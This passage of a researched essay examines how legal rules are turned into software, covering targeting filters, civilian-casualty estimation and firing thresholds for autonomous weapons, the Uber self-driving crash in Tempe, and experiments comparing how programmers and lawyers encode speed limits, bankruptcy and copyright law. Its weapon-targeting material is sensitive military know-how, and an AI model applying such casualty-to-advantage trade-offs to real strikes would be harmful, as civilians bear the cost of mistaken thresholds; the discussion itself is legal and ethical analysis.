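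| Assignment | Match weapons to targets and give the order | Do the earlier assumptions still hold? Can civilians be warned? |
| Execution | Carry out the attack | The same, until nobody can recall the weapon |
| Assessment | Record what happened | Did anyone break the law? |

The software would receive a description of the situation, the commander's goals and the restrictions in weapons treaties. It would list the available attacks, each a combination of a target, a weapon and a method, and predict the possible results of each attack and their probabilities. A model trained on examples scored by people would then score each result for military advantage and for civilian harm. For each attack, the software would multiply these scores by the probability of each result and add up the products to get an expected advantage *A* and an expected harm *H*.

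Five filters would then test every attack:

- **Treaties:** it doesn't use a banned weapon.
- **Goals:** *A* is at least the minimum that the commander has set.
- **Proportionality:** *H* / *A* ≤ *p*, where *p* is the most harm allowed per unit of advantage.
- **Minimisation:** *H* / *A* is lower than for any other available attack.
- **Choice of target:** no other target offers a similar *A* with a lower *H*.

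The software outputs a list of the attacks that pass every filter, ranked by military advantage. Kwik and colleagues would allow neural networks to make the predictions and scores, since the law doesn't prescribe how a commander should make these estimates. They would keep the filters as explicit logic, so that a lawyer could see which test an attack had failed.

Suppose the software is considering three attacks, with invented scores:

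| Attack | Advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Advantage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Large bomb at night | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Small bomb at night | 2 | 0.4 | 5 |

If the commander requires an advantage of at least 5, the small bomb fails the goals filter. But it has the lowest harm per unit of advantage, so both attacks with the large bomb fail the minimisation filter, and the list is empty. An engineer could fix this by applying the goals filter first and comparing only the attacks that remain, which would leave the night attack with the large bomb.

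Minimisation also raises a legal problem, because the filter selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, not the one with the lowest harm. It would rank an attack with an advantage of 20 and 4 expected civilian deaths above one with an advantage of 6 and 1.5 expected deaths. Kwik and colleagues reply that commanders may reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much advantage. That is a fair reading of the word "feasible" in the treaty, but the filter makes this trade-off even when the less harmful attack would achieve everything the commander wants.

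Kwik and colleagues published a structure rather than a program, so nobody has tested it. They accept that some parts, such as distinguishing fighters from civilians, may remain very hard to build, and they leave verification to future work. Testers would have to measure how accurate the predictions are for each intended use, and lawyers and logicians would have to check the filters separately. A simpler weapon might contain only a few of the parts. For example, a missile might check proportionality after a human has chosen the target.

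### Estimating civilian deaths

Civilian harm is much easier to calculate than the other score, and armed forces already calculate it. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) describes the "collateral damage estimation methodology", a standard procedure that gives commanders an estimate of how many civilians an attack may kill or injure. It has five levels of analysis and draws on test data, past strikes and computer models. One American program simulates a weapon's effects many times, and another estimates how many civilians are in an area, partly from the types of vehicles there.

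In its simplest form, the calculation divides the surroundings of the target into zones and adds up

expected deaths = Σ (people in the zone) × (each one's chance of dying)

If three people are close enough to each have a 30 per cent chance of dying and twelve others each have a 5 per cent chance, the expected number of deaths is 3 × 0.3 + 12 × 0.05 = 1.5. A planner can recalculate this for a smaller bomb, a different angle or a later hour, when the street may be empty.

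An average can hide a small chance of many deaths. A strike with a 1 per cent chance of hitting a shelter and killing 150 people also has 1.5 expected deaths. The treaty refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" but doesn't explain how to treat such a risk. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, which a blast radius doesn't capture. For example, patients can die in a hospital miles away because a strike cut off its electricity.

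Armed forces can compare the estimate with a non-combatant casualty value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which the officer in charge must ask someone more senior to approve the strike. The value is set for each operation. The strike above would need approval if the value were 1, but not if it were 2. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) cites a description of similar American practice in Afghanistan, where the estimated number of civilian casualties determined whether officers had to seek approval.

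The casualty value determines who decides, but not whether the harm is excessive. A strike below this value can still be unlawful, for instance if it would kill one civilian to destroy a single army motorcycle, and a strike above it can be lawful if the target is important enough.

### Scoring military advantage

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law*, Brenneke (2018) accepts that software can calculate expected civilian harm, but considers military advantage too complex and subjective for it to assess. He concludes that autonomous weapons can't comply with the law for the foreseeable future, and that humans must at least supervise them.

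Tomasz Zurek, one of the designers of the targeting-cycle software, has worked with others on a more detailed model that splits advantage into parts, each with a numerical weight. Vestner lists several of these parts, including ground gained, disruption of the enemy's activities, damage to enemy morale, the safety of the attacker's own troops and the protection of civilians.

This is clearer than a single score, but each part can be contested. Some legal scholars deny that the safety of the attacker's own troops counts as a military advantage, and others would count it only under strict conditions. If an attack scores 6, including 2 points for the troops' safety, a programmer who follows the scholars who exclude it would enter 4. Counting the protection of civilians as an advantage is also awkward, since it puts civilian lives on both sides of the comparison.

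The scale for scoring military advantage is arbitrary too. People who label examples from 0 to 10 might give an attack 6, while people who use 0 to 100 might give the same attack 60. The number of deaths doesn't change with the scale, so a limit on the ratio between deaths and advantage has no fixed meaning until everyone agrees on how to score advantage.

### The missing exchange rate

Even with an agreed scale, the software would need a threshold for how much advantage justifies one death. The attack with an advantage of 6 and 1.5 expected deaths has a ratio of 6 / 1.5 = 4 units of advantage per expected death.

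| Required advantage per expected death | Value of *p* | Most expected deaths allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 6 / 3 = 2 | Permitted |
| 5 | 1/5 | 6 / 5 = 1.2 | Forbidden |

No legal text sets either number, and lawyers have had little success in defining "excessive" more precisely. Vestner reports that an expert meeting organised by the ICRC in 2016 achieved little clarity. An ICRC commentary had suggested that no military advantage could justify extensive civilian losses, but critics answered that this misreads the text, because "excessive", unlike "extensive", is relative to the advantage.

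The two uncertainties can also combine. If the programmer leaves out the 2 points for the troops' safety, the ratio falls to 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7, and the attack fails even the more permissive limit.

Public opinion might favour the stricter limit for machines. In a survey for Arkin's project, 66 per cent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. The typical respondent was a young, highly educated man with a positive attitude towards robots, so the sample doesn't represent the public. A preference for higher standards also isn't enough to determine whether the ratio should be 5 or 50.

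Anderson and colleagues, one of whom used to head the Israeli army's international law department, think that autonomous weapons can be lawful. But they agree with the critics that comparing civilian harm with military advantage is "apples and oranges". They say that people can recognise excessive harm in truly gross cases but have no accepted formula for the rest. Some military lawyers instead compare a planned strike with earlier ones and look for relevant differences, much as judges do with precedents. Software could help with that if the army kept good records of its decisions and reasons, but it would still weigh civilian harm against military advantage the way those decisions did.

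### The critics' case

Many lawyers doubt that any number could express this assessment. The US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war, which Vestner quotes, says that the assessment "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis" because it often compares unlike things. On this view, a commander makes a qualitative judgement in good faith, and a score of 6 is not a real measurement.

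This objection is weakened by the fact that people often compare unlike things. A government that pays for a safer road junction, for example, has put some value on the lives it saves. Anderson and colleagues add that many military lawyers doubt whether human soldiers can apply the test either. If the judgement has no stable basis, that is a problem for human commanders as well as for machines. But a commander considers one attack at a time and can be asked to explain the decision, whereas a number in software may apply to attacks nobody has considered.

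The critics' argument about context is harder to answer. The ICRC points out that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. Suppose a commander sends out an autonomous weapon to find and attack an enemy radar, and scores the radar at 6 because bombers have to fly past it that night. If headquarters cancels the raid an hour later, the radar may be worth only 1. With 1.5 expected deaths, the ratio would fall from 4 to about 0.7, but the weapon would still have the old score. Headquarters could correct the score by radio, unless the enemy is jamming the signal.

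A user of such a weapon also doesn't know which object it will strike, or when or where, so the ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful is very hard to meet in a city.

It's also unclear how much of an operation to consider when assessing military advantage. Several states say the advantage must be assessed for an attack as a whole, not its isolated parts. Destroying one radar may achieve little by itself but a lot as part of an attack on an air-defence network. The ICRC accepts that a commander can take this into account if the strikes belong together, for example because they aim to destroy a single network. Otherwise each strike has to be justified separately. A programmer would have to tell the software which strikes belong together, since this can't be determined from their locations.

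### Numbers that people set beforehand

Supporters of such software can reply that commanders already rely on numerical cut-offs. The casualty value shows that armed forces are willing to express expected civilian deaths as a number and base decisions on it. But it doesn't show that they can calculate proportionality, because it includes only the harm. Its closest equivalent in software would be a rule about when to ask for higher authorisation. Anderson and colleagues describe a possible weapon that would fire by itself but wait for such authorisation if it estimated that civilian harm would exceed a certain level.

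A better reply is that a human can value the target beforehand, so the machine doesn't have to. The commander doesn't need a score for advantage, because each combination of a score and a ratio in the exchange-rate table gives a maximum number of expected deaths, 2 in one case and 1.2 in the other. The commander could set that limit directly in an order: "Destroy this radar tonight, but not if you expect more than one civilian death." The software would then compare expected deaths with the limit, while a human would still weigh lives against the military advantage of the particular target.

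Arkin's governor also relies on people to set the importance of targets before the mission. These values can go out of date, as the radar's did after the raid was cancelled. An order for one night and one target reduces this risk much more than a table of values meant for an entire war. For much the same reason, the ICRC recommends limiting how long autonomous weapons operate, the area they cover and the number of strikes they make. It also recommends using them only where there are no civilians.

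Where there really are no civilians or civilian objects at risk, *H* is zero and the exchange rate no longer matters. This makes proportionality easy to automate, but these are also the situations where the rule restricts attacks least. Anderson and colleagues give the examples of submarine warfare and tank battles in remote deserts.

### Could AI make the law more objective?

Elliot Winter, a British law lecturer, argues in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* that the law already contains the beginnings of a formula. Winter considers proportionality essentially utilitarian, since it requires the gain from an attack to outweigh the harm, and proposes building on the work of Jeremy Bentham. Bentham, an English philosopher of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, wanted to judge actions by adding up pleasures and pains according to features such as their intensity, duration and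 certainty. Programmers could replace these with features of military gain and civilian harm. Winter hopes states would use the opportunity to set tougher standards than the law now requires.

Bentham's list could help programmers remember what to measure. But his method assumes that pleasure and pain belong on one scale, and lives and military advantage have no common scale. The treaty also prohibits attacks that cause excessive harm, but it doesn't say that every attack with more gain than harm is lawful. Winter sees Germany's approach to driverless cars as a first sign that states are moving towards utilitarian rules, although the German ethics commission rejected offsetting one victim against another. He doesn't try to specify the algorithms and admits that developing them will be difficult.

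Vestner expects armies to put numbers on legal standards because their software won't work without numbers, but he doesn't claim that the law already contains the right ones. For instance, a state might treat a precaution as not feasible if it has less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and would seriously hinder the attack. He expects fixed levels of statistical certainty to replace the present standard, which is what a reasonable commander would have done in good faith. He also thinks that officers who get used to working with such numbers will probably apply them to their own decisions.

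This seems plausible for the parts of the law that concern predictions. Testers can compare an estimate of civilian deaths with what happened after a strike and correct the model. They can't test the exchange rate this way, because no later event will show whether 3 or 5 was right. If one army programs 3 and another programs 5, the same attack could be permitted in one army and forbidden in the other, even if each applies its number consistently.

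Written numbers would still make a strike easier to investigate than unspoken ones. An investigator could find out which limit the software had applied and whether anyone had changed it that morning, but would find it much harder to check a commander's claim that the harm didn't seem excessive. The numbers could make officers less careful, though, because people tend to rely too heavily on a computer's recommendations. An officer who sees a ratio of 4.0 on a screen may forget that the 6 was someone's opinion of a radar.

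## Acting when the facts are in doubt

The checks in weapon software all start from a fact, such as "this vehicle is a tank", and sensors rarely establish such facts with certainty. People have the same difficulty, so the legal test is what they believed and whether that belief was reasonable, even if it was wrong. In the Gibraltar case, the soldiers' mistaken belief that there was a bomb did not count against them because their superiors had given them good reasons for it. The law of war has a similar principle, the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time (Nathan Wood, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, 2026).

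### From a belief to a probability

A program's probability, such as 0.9 that a shape is an enemy soldier, can stand in for a reasonable belief only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the shapes scored at 0.9 are enemy soldiers. Testers can check this by comparing the program's scores with the truth in thousands of cases. But the result holds only for conditions like those in the test, and an enemy will try to create different ones. The ICRC therefore expects anyone who activates an autonomous weapon to understand how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect its sensors.

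The probability must also rest on enough evidence. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes a test proposed by the legal scholar Adil Haque. Under this test, the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming any belief at all. A probability addresses only the first condition. A program might output 0.9 after one blurred video frame or after ten minutes of steady observation, and the single frame would probably fail Haque's test. An engineer could require a minimum observation time before the program may use its score.

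Someone then has to choose how high the score must be. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *C*₁ the cost of attacking someone the law protects, and *C*₂ the cost of sparing a lawful target. An attack is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*₁. Holding fire is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pC*₂. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

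(1 − *p*)*C*₁ < *pC*₂

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

The threshold for firing depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If killing a civilian by mistake is 9 times as bad as letting a fighter go, the threshold is 90 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. The formula leaves out harm to bystanders, which the proportionality test covers, and it assumes that the weapon must fire now or not at all. If the weapon can wait, checking the target again is often better than either firing immediately or letting the target go.

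The law doesn't specify *C*₁ or *C*₂. It probably comes closest in the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, which Schmitt and Schauss quote. Under this guidance, the certainty an attacker needs depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would cause to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. Harm to the attacker's own forces corresponds to *C*₂ and harm to protected people to *C*₁, but the guidance doesn't quantify either.

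The harm from hesitating may also differ between a soldier and a machine, because a soldier who hesitates in front of an armed man may die, while a drone may only be lost. If *C*₁ is 20, the threshold is 50 per cent when *C*₂ is also 20, but 95 per cent when *C*₂ is 1. A drone that protects nobody should therefore need much stronger evidence before firing than a soldier in the same situation.

### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

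Suppose a district has 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, and a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians.

| | Flagged as a fighter | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilians | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 68 people, and only 19 of them are fighters. The chance that a flagged person is a fighter is therefore about 28 per cent, which is below even a 50 per cent threshold. An officer who knows only that the classifier is "95 per cent accurate" might honestly believe that a flagged person is almost certainly a fighter, but it would be hard to call that belief reasonable when the calculation takes only a minute.

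The result depends on the base rate, the share of fighters among the people the classifier examines. In a trench system where 980 of 1,000 people are fighters, the same classifier flags 931 fighters and 1 civilian, so 99.9 per cent of its flags are correct. A camera image doesn't show the base rate, so somebody has to estimate it for each place, and it changes as civilians flee or return.

To be 90 per cent sure that a flagged person in the district is a fighter, the army would need a classifier that is right about 99.8 per cent of the time for both fighters and civilians. A second sensor would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 18 fighters and 2 or 3 civilians would be flagged by both, and a person flagged by both would have an 88 per cent chance of being a fighter. But two cameras' mistakes would not be independent if poor light led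 both to mistake a broom for a rifle.

### How much doubt counts

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 contains a similar rule for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Schmitt and Schauss reject a literal reading, which would require 100 per cent certainty and rule out nearly every attack, because states have never fought that way. The treaty's negotiators rejected a more precise proposal, which would have protected a person until there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act, and left open how much doubt should prevent an attack.

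States have filled the gap in different ways. Under the British military manual, the rule applies only when there is "substantial doubt", and it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, describes another state that weighs any remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking. That approach comes close to writing *C*₂ into the rule.

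The United States, which never ratified the treaty, used to deny in its military manual that customary law contained such a presumption. A 2023 revision made the presumption a commander's starting point. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a military lawyer objects that legal advisers must now tell commanders to presume that a target is a civilian, but cannot specify how much certainty would overcome the presumption. A programmer would also need that threshold to write the presumption into an autonomous weapon.

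Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, has proposed borrowing levels of proof from American courts. An attack on enemy soldiers or military equipment would require only reasonable suspicion. An attack on a normally civilian object would require probable cause, and an attack on a civilian who seems to be taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the civilian is more likely than not to be taking part. Only this last standard has an obvious number, 50 per cent. Under the threshold formula, that number implies that killing a civilian by mistake is no worse than sparing a fighter by mistake, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in the civilian's favour. The low standard for soldiers is easier to defend, because the base rate is high in a conventional battle and little further evidence is needed.

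Some of the disagreement is about what an attacker should presume when it is unclear whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. Michael Schmitt has argued that the attacker could presume participation when the civilian's own choices created the doubt. Nils Melzer, defending the ICRC's view, answers that soldiers may have doubts about people simply because of where they are, for instance because they are approaching a checkpoint. A program applying Schmitt's presumption would have to determine whether the person's own choices created the doubt.

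Schmitt and Schauss also oppose requiring a fixed level of certainty, since what is reasonable depends on the situation. The formula allows for this because its threshold changes with the stakes, but a weapon that has lost radio contact would keep its old threshold.

### Surrender and wounds

The presumption protects people who may be civilians. Soldiers are protected if the attacker should recognise that they are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight back.

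The ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon can recognise surrender or incapacitating wounds. There is no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium, for example, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical help. Their legal status can change within seconds.

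Wood replies that the treaty protects soldiers who "clearly" express an intention to surrender, so an attacker doesn't have to guess at unexpressed intentions. Machines can recognise a soldier laying down arms and raising both hands, and some South Korean sentry guns reportedly do so already. A wounded soldier who goes on fighting remains a lawful target. What an attacker should recognise also depends on the attacker's position. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams, but the pilot of a fast jet can't, and the law still allows the jet. Wood thinks the law should also allow machines with poor sensors but limit where people may use them.

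The comparison with the jet works for a single strike but is weaker for a swarm that keeps searching a trench for anyone who moves. The ICRC warns that if such weapons can't recognise surrender or wounds, using them on a large scale may violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Wood largely accepts this point. A weapon that would certainly kill every enemy soldier is unlawful, so either it must be able to recognise those who are out of the fight, or its users must limit it to uses that can't kill the wounded, such as a single strike.

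### A bomb, a drone and a mop

Wood's main argument is that the principle of distinction is a duty on the people who attack, and it concerns what they direct their weapons at. Critics misread it, Wood says, when they ask whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians, because a rifle or a bomb can't do that either.

In Wood's example, an enemy command centre in a city contains mostly soldiers and five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. Destroying it is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker has a precision bomb, which would kill everyone inside, and a small armed drone, which recognises uniforms reliably and weapons less so. The drone would kill all the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

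Wood rejects the distinction between a bomb that kills civilians incidentally and a drone that picks them out and shoots them. Wood argues that the drone is not an agent and attacks nobody. The commander attacks, and directs the attack at the building in both cases. Since the drone is expected to kill fewer civilians, the duty to take precautions normally makes it unlawful to choose the bomb.

The ICRC holds that each strike is a separate attack that must be lawful. On that view, the shot at the cleaner is an attack on a civilian, and a commander who expects several such shots has a serious legal problem. Wood and the ICRC also disagree about vehicles. Wood thinks it can be lawful to use an anti-tank weapon that may mistake construction machinery for tanks, if the tanks matter enough and no better weapon is available. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against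 military vehicles where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

Wood's argument about the command centre is the stronger one, because it is hard to see how the law could protect civilians by requiring the weapon that kills more of them. But the example depends on nearly everyone in the building being a soldier, and on the walls limiting where the drone can go. In the district with 20 fighters, a drone with a 95 per cent accurate classifier would shoot 49 civilians and 19 fighters, and the commander would have no single building to name as the target.

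For wars in which fighters wear no uniform, Wood recommends a program that treats everyone as a civilian until they use a weapon, for example by pointing it at friendly troops. It would not attack lookouts or people carrying supplies without conclusive evidence against them, even though some are lawful targets. This gives up many lawful attacks to avoid unlawful ones, which amounts to setting *C*₁ far above *C*₂.

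The ICRC would still object that sensors can miss the deciding fact. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps his protection, but one who steals them for the enemy loses it for as long as he is taking part, and the two thefts look the same on camera. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and allows others to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Wood's cautious program would hold fire on the thief, so the example is a stronger objection to target profiles that rely on suspicious behaviour than to his program. Users would find it harder to make the program wait for a clear act when they are losing soldiers to lookouts with mobile phones.

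### The pedestrian in Tempe

A moving car has no equivalent of holding fire, because it keeps going if its software does nothing. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The safety operator behind the wheel had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had registered.

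| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
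| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It treated unknown objects as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along her lane like other traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

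The software didn't have to identify her, because every label was compatible with something moving steadily towards the car's lane, as she was. But the program kept only one label at a time, which turned uncertainty about what the object was into a confident, wrong prediction of where it would go.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the software didn't brake hard, because its designers had allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, if the software had braked at its limit as soon as it detected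 the emergency, with the faster build-up of braking force that Uber later allowed, the car would have hit at about 23 mph.

### Braking before the label is certain

The threshold formula also applies to braking if *C*₁ is the harm from braking hard unnecessarily and *C*₂ the harm from hitting someone. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad, the car should brake whenever the chance of a person in its path exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. This is far below the high probability required before a weapon fires.

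At so low a threshold, most hard stops would be unnecessary, and unnecessary stops can injure people. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't attribute these to needless braking, but they show why a designer can't treat *C*₁ as zero.

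A car has an advantage over a weapon here, because it can respond by degrees. It can ease off the accelerator at a 1 per cent chance of a collision and brake hard at 20 per cent, and slowing down also gives its sensors more time. In Tempe the car had more than five seconds to do this.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. It removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. It also left Volvo's own emergency braking on, which it had previously disabled during automated driving. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, the simulated car classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but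 by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

Newer planning software can weigh degrees of risk when choosing a manoeuvre. The planner that Halder and colleagues described in 2026 puts collision risk first, so it can score a slower plan higher when something might step into the road, even if the car has not identified it. But if the lowest risk level covers everything up to 1 per cent, the planner will treat a 0.9 per cent chance of hitting someone the same as no chance at all.

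## How lawyers and engineers write and apply the same rule

Someone at Uber decided that a test car should wait a second before braking, and someone has to set the width of a planner's risk levels. No statute contains either number, so two careful people could choose differently. To study such choices, several research groups since 2013 have given programmers, lawyers or both the same legal text and compared the programs they wrote. The programs differed widely, even when the text was a speed limit.

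### One drive, 52 programs

Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of the US military academy at West Point ran an experiment on speeding tickets with Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and matched it with data on the speed limits along the route. Then 52 programmers, working alone, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students and had two weeks. Some had to implement "the letter of the law", while others received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

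All the programs used the same speeds and limits. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, reports that some issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The programmers had to decide what counts as one offence and how much excess speed to tolerate. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and a sensor records 49, 51, 52, 50, 53, 58 and 49.

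| What earns a ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 4 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above the limit | 2 |
| Every reading more than 5 km/h above the limit | 1 |
| Every reading more than 10 km/h above the limit | 0 |

A police officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket. When a sensor records continuously, the programmer has to decide how many tickets to issue for a series of readings. The programmer also has to decide how much tolerance to allow. On hills, the test car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly at it, so a program with no tolerance would fine drivers for something they could hardly prevent.

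Some of the students who had followed the letter of the law noticed that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that when the researchers asked the programmers if they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, only one said yes, and only if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

The experiment covered a single drive. Because the programmers had no legal training, it doesn't show whether lawyers would have agreed more. It also concerned enforcement. The same four researchers (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues) later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that some inefficiency is worth keeping because it protects people from perfect enforcement. A driverless car has to obey the limit rather than enforce it, but its programmer faces a similar choice about how to score a violation.

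### Fifteen versions of a bankruptcy law

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether putting a lawyer on the team helps. They used an excerpt from American bankruptcy law listing debts that a bankrupt person must still pay, including debts from fraud, family support such as child maintenance, and student loans, unless repaying the loan would cause "undue hardship". The list is a fixed rule, while the hardship exception is a standard that leaves a lot to the judge's discretion.

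Five programmers worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. The programmers were advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience, and the law students had some professional legal experience. Each of the 15 teams had up to five hours to build a website that asks people about their debts and predicts how the law applies to them.

The list should have been easy to program, because the three kinds of debt are independent and the program only has to check each one and give advice on all that apply. Only two of the 15 programs did this correctly, one from the six teams with a law student and one from the nine without. These groups are too small to rule out that a law student helps somewhat, but adding one clearly didn't solve the problem.

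Several programmers concluded from the text that people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. One remarked that this "doesn't seem right" but kept that reading. Other programs stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had a student loan would never learn that a court might cancel it.

The law students generally understood the law, but they had trouble conveying it to the programmers. Five of the six mixed teams relied on a written outline or a flowchart. Some of these didn't specify what the program should do after a particular answer, so the programmer had to guess. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the program. In another team, the law student noticed that the program jumped to the wrong question, but the programmer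 said any problem must be in the outline, and they didn't fix it.

In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student read passages from judgments aloud, asked what each of the programmer's files did, and eventually wrote the instructions as a series of "if" and "else if" statements. In the successful team without a lawyer, one programmer doubted the other's reading of the statute and looked it up.

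The teams also treated the hardship exception very differently.

| What the program did with "undue hardship" | Programmers only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the phrase and left the user to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Left the exception out | 1 | 0 |
| Used a stricter test than the courts do | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

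None of the teams without a law student noticed that the phrase was ambiguous, although three came across the courts' main test while searching online. Most simply copied the phrase into a question. GPT-4.1 similarly turned vague phrases in German traffic law into labels such as "safe distance".

The courts' main test depends partly on whether the debtor could keep up a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loan. The law students knew that this phrase was vague, but they thought a computer needed a sharp boundary. Many of them replaced it with the federal poverty line, which is about $30,000 a year for a household of four. A family of four with an income of $33,000 and heavy medical bills would not qualify under that rule, yet courts have cancelled the loans of many people who were not living in poverty. Judges even allow debtors small pleasures, such as keeping a pet.

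The law students, who best understood the law's flexibility, were therefore the ones who removed it. A programmer might have suggested a score that combined income, illness and other facts, or a way to refer borderline cases to a person. But the law students had usually settled the design by the time the programmers received a flowchart.

After finishing, 15 of the 19 programmers and none of the six law students said they would let court clerks use their program to decide real cases. Two of the programmers who refused had discussed the law at length with their partners, and one of those two belonged to the mixed team that got the list right.

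Escher and colleagues think their experiment resembles a hackathon or a small charity's project, and warn against applying its results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. The teams worked for a few hours and did not have to test systematically, and the trials took place in 2021, before programmers could ask a chatbot to explain a statute. A current language model would probably have corrected the misreading about fraud. It might not have changed the law students' decision to use the poverty line, which was deliberate.

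### Three lawyers and a copyright act

Putting a lawyer in charge of the code removes the communication problem, but lawyers can still encode the same text differently. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) gave parts of the Australian Copyright Act to three legally trained research assistants, who all encoded them in the same programming language. The language is based on defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties and exceptions that researchers also use for road rules.

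In the first week each coder independently encoded four exceptions to copyright, such as copying for research or study. In the second week they encoded three other sections, but first held a two-hour meeting to agree on the key terms. The researchers then compared the coders in pairs:

similarity = items that both coders wrote / average number of items per coder

For example, if one coder defines 60 terms, another defines 40, and 5 match, the similarity is 5 / 50, or 10 per cent. The table gives the average over the three pairs.

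| | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 17% | 39% |

In the clean-up, the researchers made capitalisation and tense consistent, dropped words such as "the", and repaired rules that would not run. This alone raised the similarity of terms in the first week from 4 to 40 per cent, which suggests that much of the original difference was stylistic. But even with agreed terms and a clean-up, the coders had only about two in five rules in common.

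That figure probably overstates their disagreement, because different rules can have the same effect. One section gives the owners of literary works a right over commercial rental but excludes computer programs. One coder wrote a single rule with the condition "not a computer program", while another excluded them by writing a general rule and a stronger rule for the exception.

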